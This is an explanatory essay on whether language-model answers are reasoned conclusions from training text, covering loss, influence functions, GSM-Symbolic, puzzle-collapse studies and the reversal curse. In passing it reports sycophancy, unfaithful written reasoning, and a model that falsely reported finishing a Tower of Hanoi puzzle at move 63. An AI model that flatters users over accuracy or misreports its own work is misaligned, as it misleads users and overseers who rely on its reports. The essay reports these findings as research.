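# Whether a language model's answers are conclusions reasoned from its training text

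## What it would mean for an answer to be a conclusion from the training text

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train them on a sizeable part of the written record, including web pages, books, academic papers and computer code. These documents are the model's training text, and the model cannot reread them when it answers a question. Because the training text covers so much, readers might take an answer to be what the written record implies, as though the model had gone through the documents and drawn a conclusion. Whether they are right depends both on how models work and on what counts as a conclusion.

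### From documents to weights

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In a calculation called a forward pass, it takes in a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might assign the highest probability to "be". To write more than one token, the program picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs another forward pass.

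During training the model makes a prediction at every point in a document, and the training program compares it with the token that actually follows. The error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

loss = −log P(next token | the tokens before it)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, while a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Backpropagation, a procedure from calculus, then calculates how much each of the model's weights contributed to the loss, and a second procedure moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The weights are the numbers inside the model that determine its predictions, and they are the only part of it that stores what it has learned.

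Pretraining, the first and longest stage, repeats this over text that is often trillions of words long. It yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Developers train the model on requests paired with good responses and on people's rankings of alternative responses. They also train it on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, as *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of documents, and researchers use it in experiments to control what a model learns.

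A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so in a conversation it can draw only on what its weights hold and on its context, which is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) illustrates learning in context with a prompt that pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and leaves a blank beside 4. Models fill in 9. They have picked up the rule y = 2x + 1 without a change to any weight, and they don't carry it into a new conversation.

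The most advanced models also write out intermediate reasoning, or chain of thought, before the final answer. A forward pass runs through a fixed number of layers, so it cannot in general carry out a calculation whose length grows with the difficulty of the problem. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that written steps get around this limit because the model can write a partial result, read it back as part of the context, and continue for as many steps as the problem needs. The paper cites an idealized analysis by Merrill and Sabharwal, in which a model that writes t(n) tokens for an input of length n can carry out any computation that takes a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, t(n) steps. Written reasoning is faithful when it reports what determined the answer, which it does not always do.

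### Evidence and support

Logicians commonly distinguish deduction, induction and abduction. Floridi, Morley and colleagues explain the difference with a wet lawn in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025). Deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if its premises are. Rain wets every uncovered lawn and it rained last night, so this uncovered lawn got wet. Induction generalizes from instances. The lawn was wet after each of the last fifty rainy nights, so it will probably be wet after the next one. Abduction infers a likely cause from an effect, as when someone finds the lawn wet in the morning and supposes that it rained. Someone may have left a sprinkler on, so a careful reasoner compares the possible explanations before choosing the best.

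Evidence supports a claim when it proves the claim or makes it more probable. Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, distinguishes overall support, the probability of a hypothesis given the total evidence, from incremental support, the rise in probability that a piece of evidence brings. Suppose it rains on 30 nights in 100, rain always wets the lawn, and a sprinkler wets it on one in ten nights without rain. If the lawn is wet, the probability that it rained is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.07), or about 0.81. Now suppose the street is also dry, which happens after only one rainy night in fifty but after every night without rain. The probability of rain falls to about 0.08. The wet lawn still gives rain some incremental support, and someone who considered only the lawn would have reasoned properly to a conclusion that the total evidence makes unlikely.

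In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out the requirement of total evidence, the rule that a conclusion should rest on all the relevant evidence one has. The philosopher Patrick Suppes doubted the rule. In *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence* (1966), he pointed out that deductive logic has no such requirement (a valid argument stays valid whatever premises one adds), and that people forecast the weather or catch a ball without listing their evidence. He added that one might find it impossible to lay out everything that bears on how long a personal acquaintance will live. Suppes thought that the paradoxes behind the rule disappear once one keeps track of which probabilities already take the evidence into account. The two positions are perhaps closer than they look, because Carnap, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, regarded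 the requirement as part of the methodology of induction, a rule for applying the logic to what a person knows.

The rule is hard for a language model to meet, because no step in a forward pass surveys the training text. It is also not obvious what counts as the model's evidence, which could be the whole training text or only what the weights retain of it. A person who reads an answer as a conclusion from the written record takes the evidence to be the whole text.

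### Three claims that are easy to run together

Someone who remarks of an answer that "the model reasoned to this" may be making any of three claims:

- The support claim: the training text supports the answer.
- The process claim: the steps that produced the answer track that support, moving from what documents contain to what follows from it.
- The sensitivity claim: the answer would have differed had the evidence differed.

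Each can be true while the others are false. Suppose the training text contains a council report that gives a bridge's weight limit as 10 tonnes and, elsewhere, a brochure that gives a certain lorry's weight as 12 tonnes. A user asks whether the lorry may cross the bridge. One model answers no, but only because it answers no to every question about heavy vehicles. The text supports this answer, but the model never compared the two figures and would have answered no even if the report had given a limit of 20 tonnes. Another model compares the figures the wrong way round and answers yes. Its answer depends on the evidence, since a limit of 20 tonnes would have changed it to no, but the text does not support the answer, and the comparison that produced it was backwards.

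The process claim is harder to isolate. Suppose a model compares the two figures correctly and answers no, but the training text also contains a later notice that engineers have strengthened the bridge to carry 40 tonnes. The model reasoned soundly from the two documents, but the training text as a whole does not support its answer. Suppose also that post-training has made the model so cautious that it would have answered no even if the two figures had supported a yes. Then the answer is not sensitive to the evidence either.

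Gottlieb and colleagues draw on a similar distinction from the philosophy of action, between a reason that counts in favour of an act and the reason that moves someone to do it. Health is a reason to eat vegetables, but someone may eat them to placate her parents. Similarly, the training documents may support a correct answer without being the reason the model gave it. The three claims therefore need different tests. Researchers can check support by reading the documents. To check sensitivity, they have to change the documents and train a model on the changed version, which is why fine-tuning is so useful in experiments. The process is the hardest to check, because researchers must either look inside the model or infer how it works from a pattern of successes and failures.

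### Why training text is not simply evidence

Evidence in Carnap's sense is a set of facts that someone knows or assumes. The training text is a collection of documents, and many of them are novels, jokes, advertisements and mistakes. Selecting better documents would not remove every false statement, because good documents contain them too. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, searched an open collection of pretraining documents and found educational passages that deliberately present wrong reasoning, including one illustrating a "common mistake in applying the demand and supply framework". A base model given an exam question might continue with a wrong answer followed by an explanation of why it is wrong, which would be a good prediction of what a textbook would contain.

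Repetition is a subtler problem, and it follows from the formula for the loss. Suppose that 70 documents end a certain sentence with one word, 30 end it with the opposite word, and nothing earlier in the documents distinguishes them. A model that gives the majority word a probability of q, and the other word the rest, has an average loss of

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.7. There it comes to about 0.61. At q = 0.99 it is about 1.39, even if the majority word is the true one. The loss is also the same whether the 70 documents are separate investigations or copies of one press release, a difference that would matter a great deal to anyone weighing evidence. In practice the surrounding text usually does differ, so a model can learn that a claim turns up in tabloids and its denial in journals. That still amounts to learning who writes what. Floridi and colleagues observe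 that a model whose training text was solely astrological would give astrologically plausible answers.

Some of the information in the training text is also lost during training. Millière and Buckner note that models memorize some passages word for word, but their capacity to do so is limited. Most documents make only small adjustments to the weights, mixed in with the adjustments from all the others, and a decisive fact that appears in a single document may have very little effect. The training text can therefore support a conclusion that the information retained in the weights does not.

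When developers reward the responses people prefer during post-training, they reward some habits that have little to do with evidence. These include sycophancy, the tendency to favour agreement with the user over accuracy, and, according to Floridi and colleagues, offering an explanation where a person would admit to not knowing. Yet post-training also makes it fair to mark a model's answers right or wrong. Chan and colleagues argue that a base model is trained only to produce plausible text, so any valid conclusion it produces is a by-product, whereas post-training makes correctness part of the goal. If they are right, the stage that does most to make a model's answers resemble conclusions also pulls them away from the pretraining documents.

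### The dispute over the word "reasoning"

Everyone in the debate accepts that models generate tokens from learned probabilities. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a process can be reasoning.

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that a model's answers are not conclusions reasoned from its training text. A model is a function from a context to a probability distribution over the next token. Training fits that function to the frequencies in the text, and the loss doesn't require it to respect logic. The model can therefore give different distributions for two logically equivalent prompts, and it can give a conclusion that follows validly from a prompt a probability well below 1. When a model does behave consistently, Højer attributes this to regularities in the data. He proposes measuring how far a model's predictions shift when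 someone rewrites a prompt without changing its logic. He would also replace "reasoning" with "inference" in the statistical sense of generalizing from a sample.

Floridi and colleagues reach a similar view by considering abduction. Asked why a car might not start on a cold morning, a model may mention a weak battery and thickened oil, then settle on the battery as likelier. Although this reads like a mechanic weighing explanations, a model can produce it without weighing anything, because the training text contains many such explanations that end with the likeliest cause. This would account for failures as well as successes, since a model should do well where the common explanation is correct and badly where unusual evidence calls for an unusual one. The weakness of this account is that it can explain away almost any success. When models beat people at abstract puzzles, Floridi and colleagues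 reply that similar puzzles may have been in the training text, which is possible but has to be checked against the text itself.

Gottlieb and colleagues allow that models may think, though only by association. They distinguish inference from association by what can change the transition from one thought to another. Reasons can change an inference, but only repeated exposure or reward and punishment can change an association. They liken pretraining to repeated exposure and post-training to reward and punishment. They argue that reasons offered in conversation cannot affect a model's thinking, because a reason affects a thinker only if the thinker believes it, a model's beliefs, if it has any, lie in its weights, and conversation does not change the weights. This argument depends heavily on the premise that a model's beliefs lie in its weights. A model can respond to three examples in a prompt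 by working out a rule, and Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this does not look much like associative learning.

The opposing camp judges a process by what it does. Kempt and Lavie define reasoning as an ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and they argue that imitating the steps of a person thinking a problem through can achieve this. A model with written reasoning tries an approach, builds each step on its earlier output, and corrects itself. They think the popular image of the "stochastic parrot", a machine that recombines phrases by chance, fitted earlier models but not these. They also concede that the process is brittle and lacks common sense.

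This position is persuasive because a system can be described at more than one level. Millière and Buckner warn against a "redescription fallacy", which is to conclude that a model only predicts tokens because pretraining minimizes prediction error. The goal that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system came to do. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, compare the objection that a hundred-dollar bill is "just" dyed linen and cotton, when it is also worth a hundred dollars. (Cappelen and Dever, who start from plain observations such as that ChatGPT answers questions, say they are not functionalists.) This does not prove that models reason, but it does mean that Højer's description of the loss cannot settle whether they do, and that someone has to examine trained models.

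Judging by function requires more than counting correct answers, because a model can correctly answer a question about the name of a logical fallacy from memory alone. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search in which both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on the results of earlier steps. They contrast it with memorization, which reproduces text almost exactly, and with what they call comprehension, which relies on learned associations.

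Much therefore depends on how strictly one defines reasoning. For the philosopher Paul Boghossian, a person infers something only if she takes her premises to support it, and Millière and Buckner find the case for models tenuous by that standard. They report suggestive evidence that models can meet a more modest one, which requires procedures that work the same way whatever the subject matter. Researchers trained a small network to follow chains of variable assignments in short programs, such as "a is 5, b is a, what is b?", and it developed a mechanism that worked regardless of the variables and values. Large models trained on ordinary text can also form a general circuit for syllogisms, but knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it when a valid conclusion is unbelievable, a weakness similar to one found in people.

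Readers can assess the support, process and sensitivity claims without first settling what "reasoning" means. Someone who reserves the word for conscious beings can still ask whether the steps behind an answer track the evidence for it.

### Reasoning out of context

It is harder to tell where an answer came from when the model doesn't write out its steps, because there is no written reasoning to examine. Researchers call it out-of-context reasoning when a model reaches a conclusion that takes reasoning, although neither the facts nor the steps appear in context. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking a model who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born and telling it to answer immediately. The correct answer is Camilo José Cela. To reach it, the model presumably has to combine Swift's birth year, 1989, with the list of laureates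 inside a forward pass. If it first writes down that Swift was born in 1989, the same deduction becomes reasoning in context, even though both facts still come from the weights.

Evans admits that often nobody knows for sure whether a model memorized its answer, so experimenters look for questions whose answers are very unlikely to have appeared ready-made in the training text. The Swift question is probably one of them. Even with both facts in its weights, a model may fail to answer correctly, because models sometimes fail to combine facts that they can recall separately. Evans suggests that with induction, part of the reasoning may happen during training rather than when the model answers. The model finds a compact way to store many separate facts, and in doing so it may capture the pattern behind them.

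## Arithmetic and puzzle answers traced to documents and tested by rewording

A model that answers 21 when asked for (7 − 4) × 7 may have been trained on text containing that exact problem, or it may have learned how to subtract and multiply and applied the method to these numbers. The answer is the same either way, so researchers have tried to distinguish the two cases by tracing answers to the training documents that made them more likely, and by rewording questions to see whether the model still answers correctly.

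### Memorization and contaminated benchmarks

Researchers usually score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In most of machine learning, they keep these questions out of the training data so that a good score cannot come from memory. Developers of large language models can't reliably do this, because benchmark questions circulate on the web and end up in the training text, a problem called contamination. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, cite earlier work that found a high rate of contamination in many common benchmarks. They add that even a paraphrased question in the training text can affect a model's score while escaping software that searches for matching strings of words.

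*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that models did worse on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, than on the 2024 exam, although people did better on the 2025 one. This may be because the 2024 questions had had more time to leak into training text. One remedy is to test a model whose training cutoff is earlier than the questions, but this doesn't help with school arithmetic, which has been in print for centuries.

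### How an influence function works

The most direct way to find out whether a document affected an answer would be to remove it, retrain the model and measure how much less probable the answer became. This would take a complete training run for each document. An influence function estimates the result without retraining. The idea comes from 1970s statistics, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made it practical for models with up to 52 billion weights.

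The calculation starts from the finished weights, where the average loss over the training documents is (in theory) as low as it can be. Suppose that one document, x, now counts for slightly more in that average, by an amount ε. The lowest point shifts, and the weights shift with it. How far they move depends on two things. One is the gradient of the document's loss, written ∇L(x), which gives the steepness of that loss in the direction of each weight and so the direction in which the document pulls. The other is the Hessian, H, which measures how sharply the average loss curves, and therefore how strongly the rest of the training text resists the pull. Together they give

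change in the weights per unit of ε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

The last step is to multiply this by the gradient of the answer's log probability, which gives the effect of the shift on the answer:

influence of x on the answer = −∇log P(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

A positive value means that the document made the answer more probable.

The estimate can be very accurate, as a model with a single weight shows. In the earlier example, 100 documents split 70 to 30 over the last word of a sentence. If the weight is q, the probability of the majority word, training sets it at 0.7. The curvature of the average loss at that value is 0.7/0.7² + 0.3/0.3², or about 4.76, and the gradient for one of the majority documents is −1/0.7, or about −1.43. The weight therefore moves by 1.43/4.76 = 0.3 per unit of ε. Adding another copy of the document corresponds to an ε of 1/100, so the estimate is that q rises to 0.703. Retraining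 on all 101 documents gives 71/101, or about 0.703.

Large models are much harder to analyze this way. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so nobody can compute it in full for a model with billions of weights. Researchers instead use approximations that treat the model's layers as independent. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point, and there may not be a single lowest point.

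### Which documents lay behind facts and which behind arithmetic

Ruis and colleagues applied the method to two versions of Cohere's Command R model, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They drew 5 million passages, about 2.5 billion tokens, from the pretraining text that the two versions shared. For each version, they ranked every passage by its influence on the answers to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The factual questions included the height of the tallest mountain and the year the Beinecke Library opened. The mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic for the smaller version, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope of the line between two points for both. The versions wrote out their steps, and the researchers kept only kinds of problem that a version solved at least 80% of the time.

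The answers to factual questions appeared in the 500 most influential passages for 55% of questions with the smaller version and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though the researchers counted an answer as present if its steps were spread over separate passages. A lack of such sums in the sample does not fully explain these low figures. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a keyword search found passages elsewhere in the sample that contained the answers to individual steps, but these ranked too low to reach the top 500.

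Passages showing a method did rank highly. Code or a formula for calculating a slope appeared among the 100 most influential passages for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller version, and for all 20 with the larger. One was a JavaScript function that divides the difference between two y values by the difference between the x values. Passages from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content, appeared near the top about ten times as often as chance would predict.

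A passage that made one slope answer more probable tended to make the others more probable too, whereas most factual questions depended on passages of their own. This is hard to explain if the model was looking up stored answers, because different slopes would then have different sources. To test whether the pattern arose only because the questions looked alike, Ruis and colleagues repeated the analysis with questions that resembled the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared. Some of the correlation that resemblance didn't explain seemed to come from the format of the written steps, but they attribute most of it to the shared procedure.

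### What tracing can miss

Ruis and colleagues describe their results as evidence, not proof. The 5 million passages were only a sample, and the documents that mattered most for arithmetic may have been rare ones outside it. In that case, the models might have been retrieving answers. The researchers think this unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers, and the relevance of the passages they did find supports this view. They also left out the documents used in fine-tuning and treated the model's attention layers, which carry information between tokens, as fixed.

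Evidence on whether these rankings can be trusted is mixed. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They attributed this to approximation errors, fine-tuning that may not have converged, and the fact that a change in the weights need not correspond to a change in behaviour. Grosse and colleagues had already found that a document's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order. However, when Ruis and colleagues tested their version of the method on a fine-tuned model, removing the documents it ranked as influential and retraining lowered accuracy significantly more than removing the same number at random.

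In the most careful check so far, *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trained small models, of the same design as the 2019 model GPT-2, on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They then removed every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun or a mention of both Paris and France, and trained a second model on the rest. If the first model had learned something the second had not, the removed sentences were presumably responsible, and an influence function ought to find them.

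On average it gave those sentences higher scores, but the results varied widely. For sentences like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences had the right property. The best result was 35% for facts and 30% for reflexive pronouns, where an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the most influential sentences for a fact named only one of its two subjects (only Paris, say), and 19% named both. Many of the apparent misses were still relevant, in the way that "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

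These results weaken one part of Ruis and colleagues' case. If influence functions often fail to rank the sentences that state a fact highly, the absence of arithmetic answers from the top 500 passages is not strong evidence that the model didn't use them. The same method did find the answers to many factual questions, so the contrast is still some evidence, though a string such as "7 − 4 = 3" may be harder to pick out than the name of a library. The positive findings, the slope formulas and the correlation between questions, are less affected because they don't depend on an absence.

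When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that mentioned both subjects of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one, accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points, from about 20%. The models evidently got most of these answers from something other than a document that stated them, such as the general popularity of an answer or related facts.

Retraining provides more convincing evidence, and researchers have begun to use it more. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for sentences that help a model learn a grammatical rule without being examples of it. Removing the most influential ones and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences did. The validation took about 5,700 hours of GPU time. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) added data instead, and found that models trained on abstract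 procedural data before any ordinary text then learned language, code and mathematics better. This doesn't show where any particular answer came from, but it suggests that a model can learn procedures separately from the subjects to which it later applies them.

### Changing the names and numbers

A model that has learned a method should be able to apply it to new numbers. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) uses the term "robustness issue" for performance that seems adequate but proves unstable when the task changes slightly. The best-known test for this in arithmetic is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Apple. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They then filled in each template 50 times, producing 5,000 new questions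 that needed the same steps as the originals.

They tested 25 models, and also tried adding clauses that made the questions harder, such as a further price change and a discount in a question about telephone charges. In another version they added a clause that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues report these percentages of correct answers for four of the models:

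| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two further clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

In one of the questions with an irrelevant clause, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The task is to find how many kiwis he has. Size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Two of the models, o1-mini and Llama3-8B, subtracted the five smaller kiwis from Sunday's 88 to get 83 and answered 185.

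Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models cannot perform genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce steps from their training text. They suggested that the decline on new names and numbers might also indicate contamination, since most models had done suspiciously well on the original questions. The irrelevant clause hurt performance even when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without it.

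Later work has weakened the part of the argument that rests on changed names and numbers. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty, and found a significant change in only 8. They also found that the new questions tended to contain larger numbers than the old ones, a difference Mirzadeh and colleagues had played down. Accounting for it removed the effect in 4 of the 8. In one model, phi-2, the decline disappeared when it wrote a short program and left the calculation to a computer, so the fault was probably in its arithmetic and not in its plan for solving the problems. Only two models had results that Długosz and colleagues could not explain except by patterns learned from the training text.

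Mirzadeh and colleagues had already answered a similar statistical criticism. They conceded that the declines were not significant under their critics' assumptions, but argued that those assumptions were irrelevant. In their view, someone who understands a question should get it right every time if only the names change, so any inconsistency between the two versions is evidence against understanding, whatever happens to the average score. This standard is reasonable for a simple question, but a model can fall short of it through occasional slips as well as through having memorized the original.

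Długosz and colleagues did not retest the problems with irrelevant clauses, where the declines are far too large for slightly bigger numbers to explain. These declines are harder to interpret, because nearly every number in a school mathematics problem is there for a reason, and a person who has done hundreds of such problems might also try to use the five small kiwis in the calculation. Mirzadeh and colleagues give no results for people on the same questions.

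### Puzzles that grow

A year later, several of the same researchers tried puzzles whose size they could control. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg along the way, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The method is the same at every size, so a model that has really learned it might be expected to solve ten disks as well as five, as long as it can carry out the extra moves.

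Shojaee and colleagues tested models that write out their reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and used a simulator to check every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi (31 moves) almost perfectly, but the models began to fail at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models failed, the models also wrote less reasoning, despite having plenty of room left. Giving them the complete method in the prompt made no real difference.

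Familiarity with a puzzle also seemed to matter. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. Three pairs can cross in 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after about four. In some larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles, it made around 100 correct moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web has few worked examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles. If so, the models' competence followed the contents of their training text more closely than the difficulty of the puzzle.

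The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which, according to Lawsen, the model Claude Opus wrote. It makes three main objections:

- With six or more pairs and a boat for three, River Crossing has no solution, yet the original study marked models wrong for failing to find one.
- A long enough list of moves will not fit within a model's output limit. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 12 or 13 disks. Some models stopped early of their own accord, and one wrote that it was doing so to avoid making the answer too long.
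- Models do well when they can give the method instead of the moves. Asked for a program that solves 15 disks, which would take 32,767 moves, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

The first objection was right, and Shojaee and colleagues' revised paper leaves out those puzzles, along with Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. They point out that the collapse came much earlier in both cases. With eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, and a tendency to shorten answers doesn't easily explain an illegal move. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the output limit.

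The third objection is the most interesting because it separates knowing a method from carrying it out. But programs for the Tower of Hanoi are a standard exercise and, as Shojaee and colleagues note, probably appear in the training text, so a model could produce one from memory. Lawsen also ran only a few trials. The test shows that the models had access to the method, but it can't show that they worked it out.

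The collapse is too sudden to be explained by small slips at a constant rate. Such slips do add up, and Lawsen observes that a model with 99.99% accuracy per token has less than a 37% chance of producing 10,000 tokens without an error. But a model that solved 95% of five-disk puzzles, with the same chance of error at every move, would solve about 0.95^(255/31), or 66%, of eight-disk ones. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2%. Something must have become harder as the puzzles grew, perhaps keeping track of where the disks were.

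*BeyondBench* (2025) describes an attempt at the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi by Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Its first 22 moves were correct. In the shortest solution, the smallest disk moves on every odd-numbered turn, and the moves shown follow this pattern until move 23, when the model illegally placed the fifth disk on top of the third. It went on making illegal moves and reported at move 63 that it had finished. The shortest solution takes 127 moves for seven disks and 63 for six.

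### Newer models

The models in these studies are now old, and even in 2024 the best of them scored almost as well when only the names and numbers changed. Długosz and colleagues tested no recent or leading models. There is better evidence for puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved most of them up to level five or six, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview was close behind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the Apple study also tested, typically failed somewhere between levels one and three on the harder kinds. The newer models still failed once the puzzles became hard enough, and they got furthest on those with a simple repeating structure, such as the Tower of Hanoi.

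*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro did well on problems about rearranging stacks of blocks, even when the researchers disguised the problems to remove any mention of blocks. This makes it unlikely that the model was recalling familiar examples. Its written reasoning also grew in proportion to the length of the plan, whereas the models in the Apple study wrote less as they approached failure. The researchers infer that Gemini was working through the problems one step at a time.

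Developers have since released stronger models than these two, so the thresholds are probably out of date. Models have produced computer-checked proofs of open problems in mathematics, so the mistakes they made in 2024 on questions about kiwis are a poor guide to what they can do now.

### What a learned procedure implies

Whether applying a learned procedure counts as reasoning depends on how much novelty the definition requires. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, and contrast it with imitating steps encountered before. A model that puts new numbers into the slope formula might fail this test, but so would a pupil who does the same after a lesson on slopes, and few people would say that the pupil had merely remembered the answer.

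Floridi and colleagues are also sceptical of written steps, which they regard as a style of output that happens to accompany correct solutions in the training text. The influential passages that Ruis and colleagues found are compatible with this view, since many of them set out steps. However, style alone would not give the correct slope for a new pair of points. The model has to use the numbers in the question, and a good model does so correctly for thousands of questions newly generated from a template.

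The models that wrongly answered 185 kiwis added and subtracted correctly, so they evidently had a general method for arithmetic. Their mistake was to subtract when the problem didn't call for it. Failing to judge reliably when a procedure applies is a defect in reasoning, but it is a different defect from having only stored answers.

A learned procedure therefore supports a modest version of the process claim. When a model calculates a slope, its steps can derive the answer from the numbers in the question. The training text supplied the method, as a textbook would, but it need not have contained any evidence about that particular line. It is more accurate to say that the model reasoned with a method it learned from the documents than that it drew a conclusion from them. Nobody has yet retrained Command R without the slope formulas to see whether it would lose the ability, so even its dependence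 on those documents remains an estimate.

Many of the questions people ask a model can't be answered with a formula, such as whether a medicine works or why an empire fell. The relevant facts are often missing from the question and scattered through the training text. A model that calculates slopes perfectly might still answer such questions by repeating whatever the documents said most often.

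## Combining two facts learned from separate documents

When the facts needed to answer a question are scattered through the training text, a model has to combine them. Researchers have tested this with deductions that most people would make without noticing. The simplest reverses a single fact. If Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space, then the first woman to travel to space was Valentina Tereshkova.

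### The reversal curse

Language models turned out to be very bad at reversing a fact they had learned in only one order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on invented facts about fictitious celebrities, which no model could have seen before. In 30 of the facts, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In another 30, the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. The researchers also included other facts in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such sentences are reversible.

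After training on facts with the description first, the largest GPT-3 supplied the name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but supplied the description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. After training on facts with the name first, it scored 50% on questions in the same order and 0% on questions in the reverse order. In one run, the model rated the correct name about as likely as a random one, with average log probabilities of −10.47 and −10.28. Using larger models, a different family of models or a dataset more than ten times the size made no difference.

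When Berglund and colleagues put the sentence in the prompt, models reversed it easily. The models had evidently learned that "is" works in both directions, but they could not apply this to a fact stored in their weights.

The training loss is the likely reason that a model trained on "A is B" can fail to infer "B is A". Training on a document that says A is B makes B more probable after A, but the loss does not reward predicting A from B. Using influence functions, Grosse and colleagues found a sensitivity to word order that is consistent with this explanation.

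The effect also seems to occur outside fine-tuning experiments. GPT-4 could name a parent of a famous person 79% of the time. Given the parent's name, it identified the famous child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment, because Berglund and colleagues could not check how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text, and post-training may have made the model less likely to answer questions about private people. However, Meta's Llama-1 base models, which had no such post-training, showed a similar gap.

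Well-known facts appear in both orders, which hides the reversal curse. Rare facts may appear in only one order, however much text developers collect. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) attribute the persistence of the curse after trillions of tokens to Zipf's law, under which a few items account for most mentions and many are rarely mentioned.

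### Two lookups in one forward pass

The next simplest deduction joins two facts. Answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" requires knowing that John Lennon performed the song and that his wife was Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and Lennon is the bridge between the hops. As with the question about Taylor Swift's birth year, the interesting case is when the model has to answer immediately, without first writing down Lennon's name.

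A forward pass goes through the layers in a fixed order and never returns to an earlier one, so the second fact has to be stored in a later layer than the first. If the model works out "Lennon" in layer 20 but the name of Lennon's wife is stored only in layer 10, the model can't look up the name in that pass. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order by chance. A model limited only by the order of its layers should therefore get at least half of such questions right.

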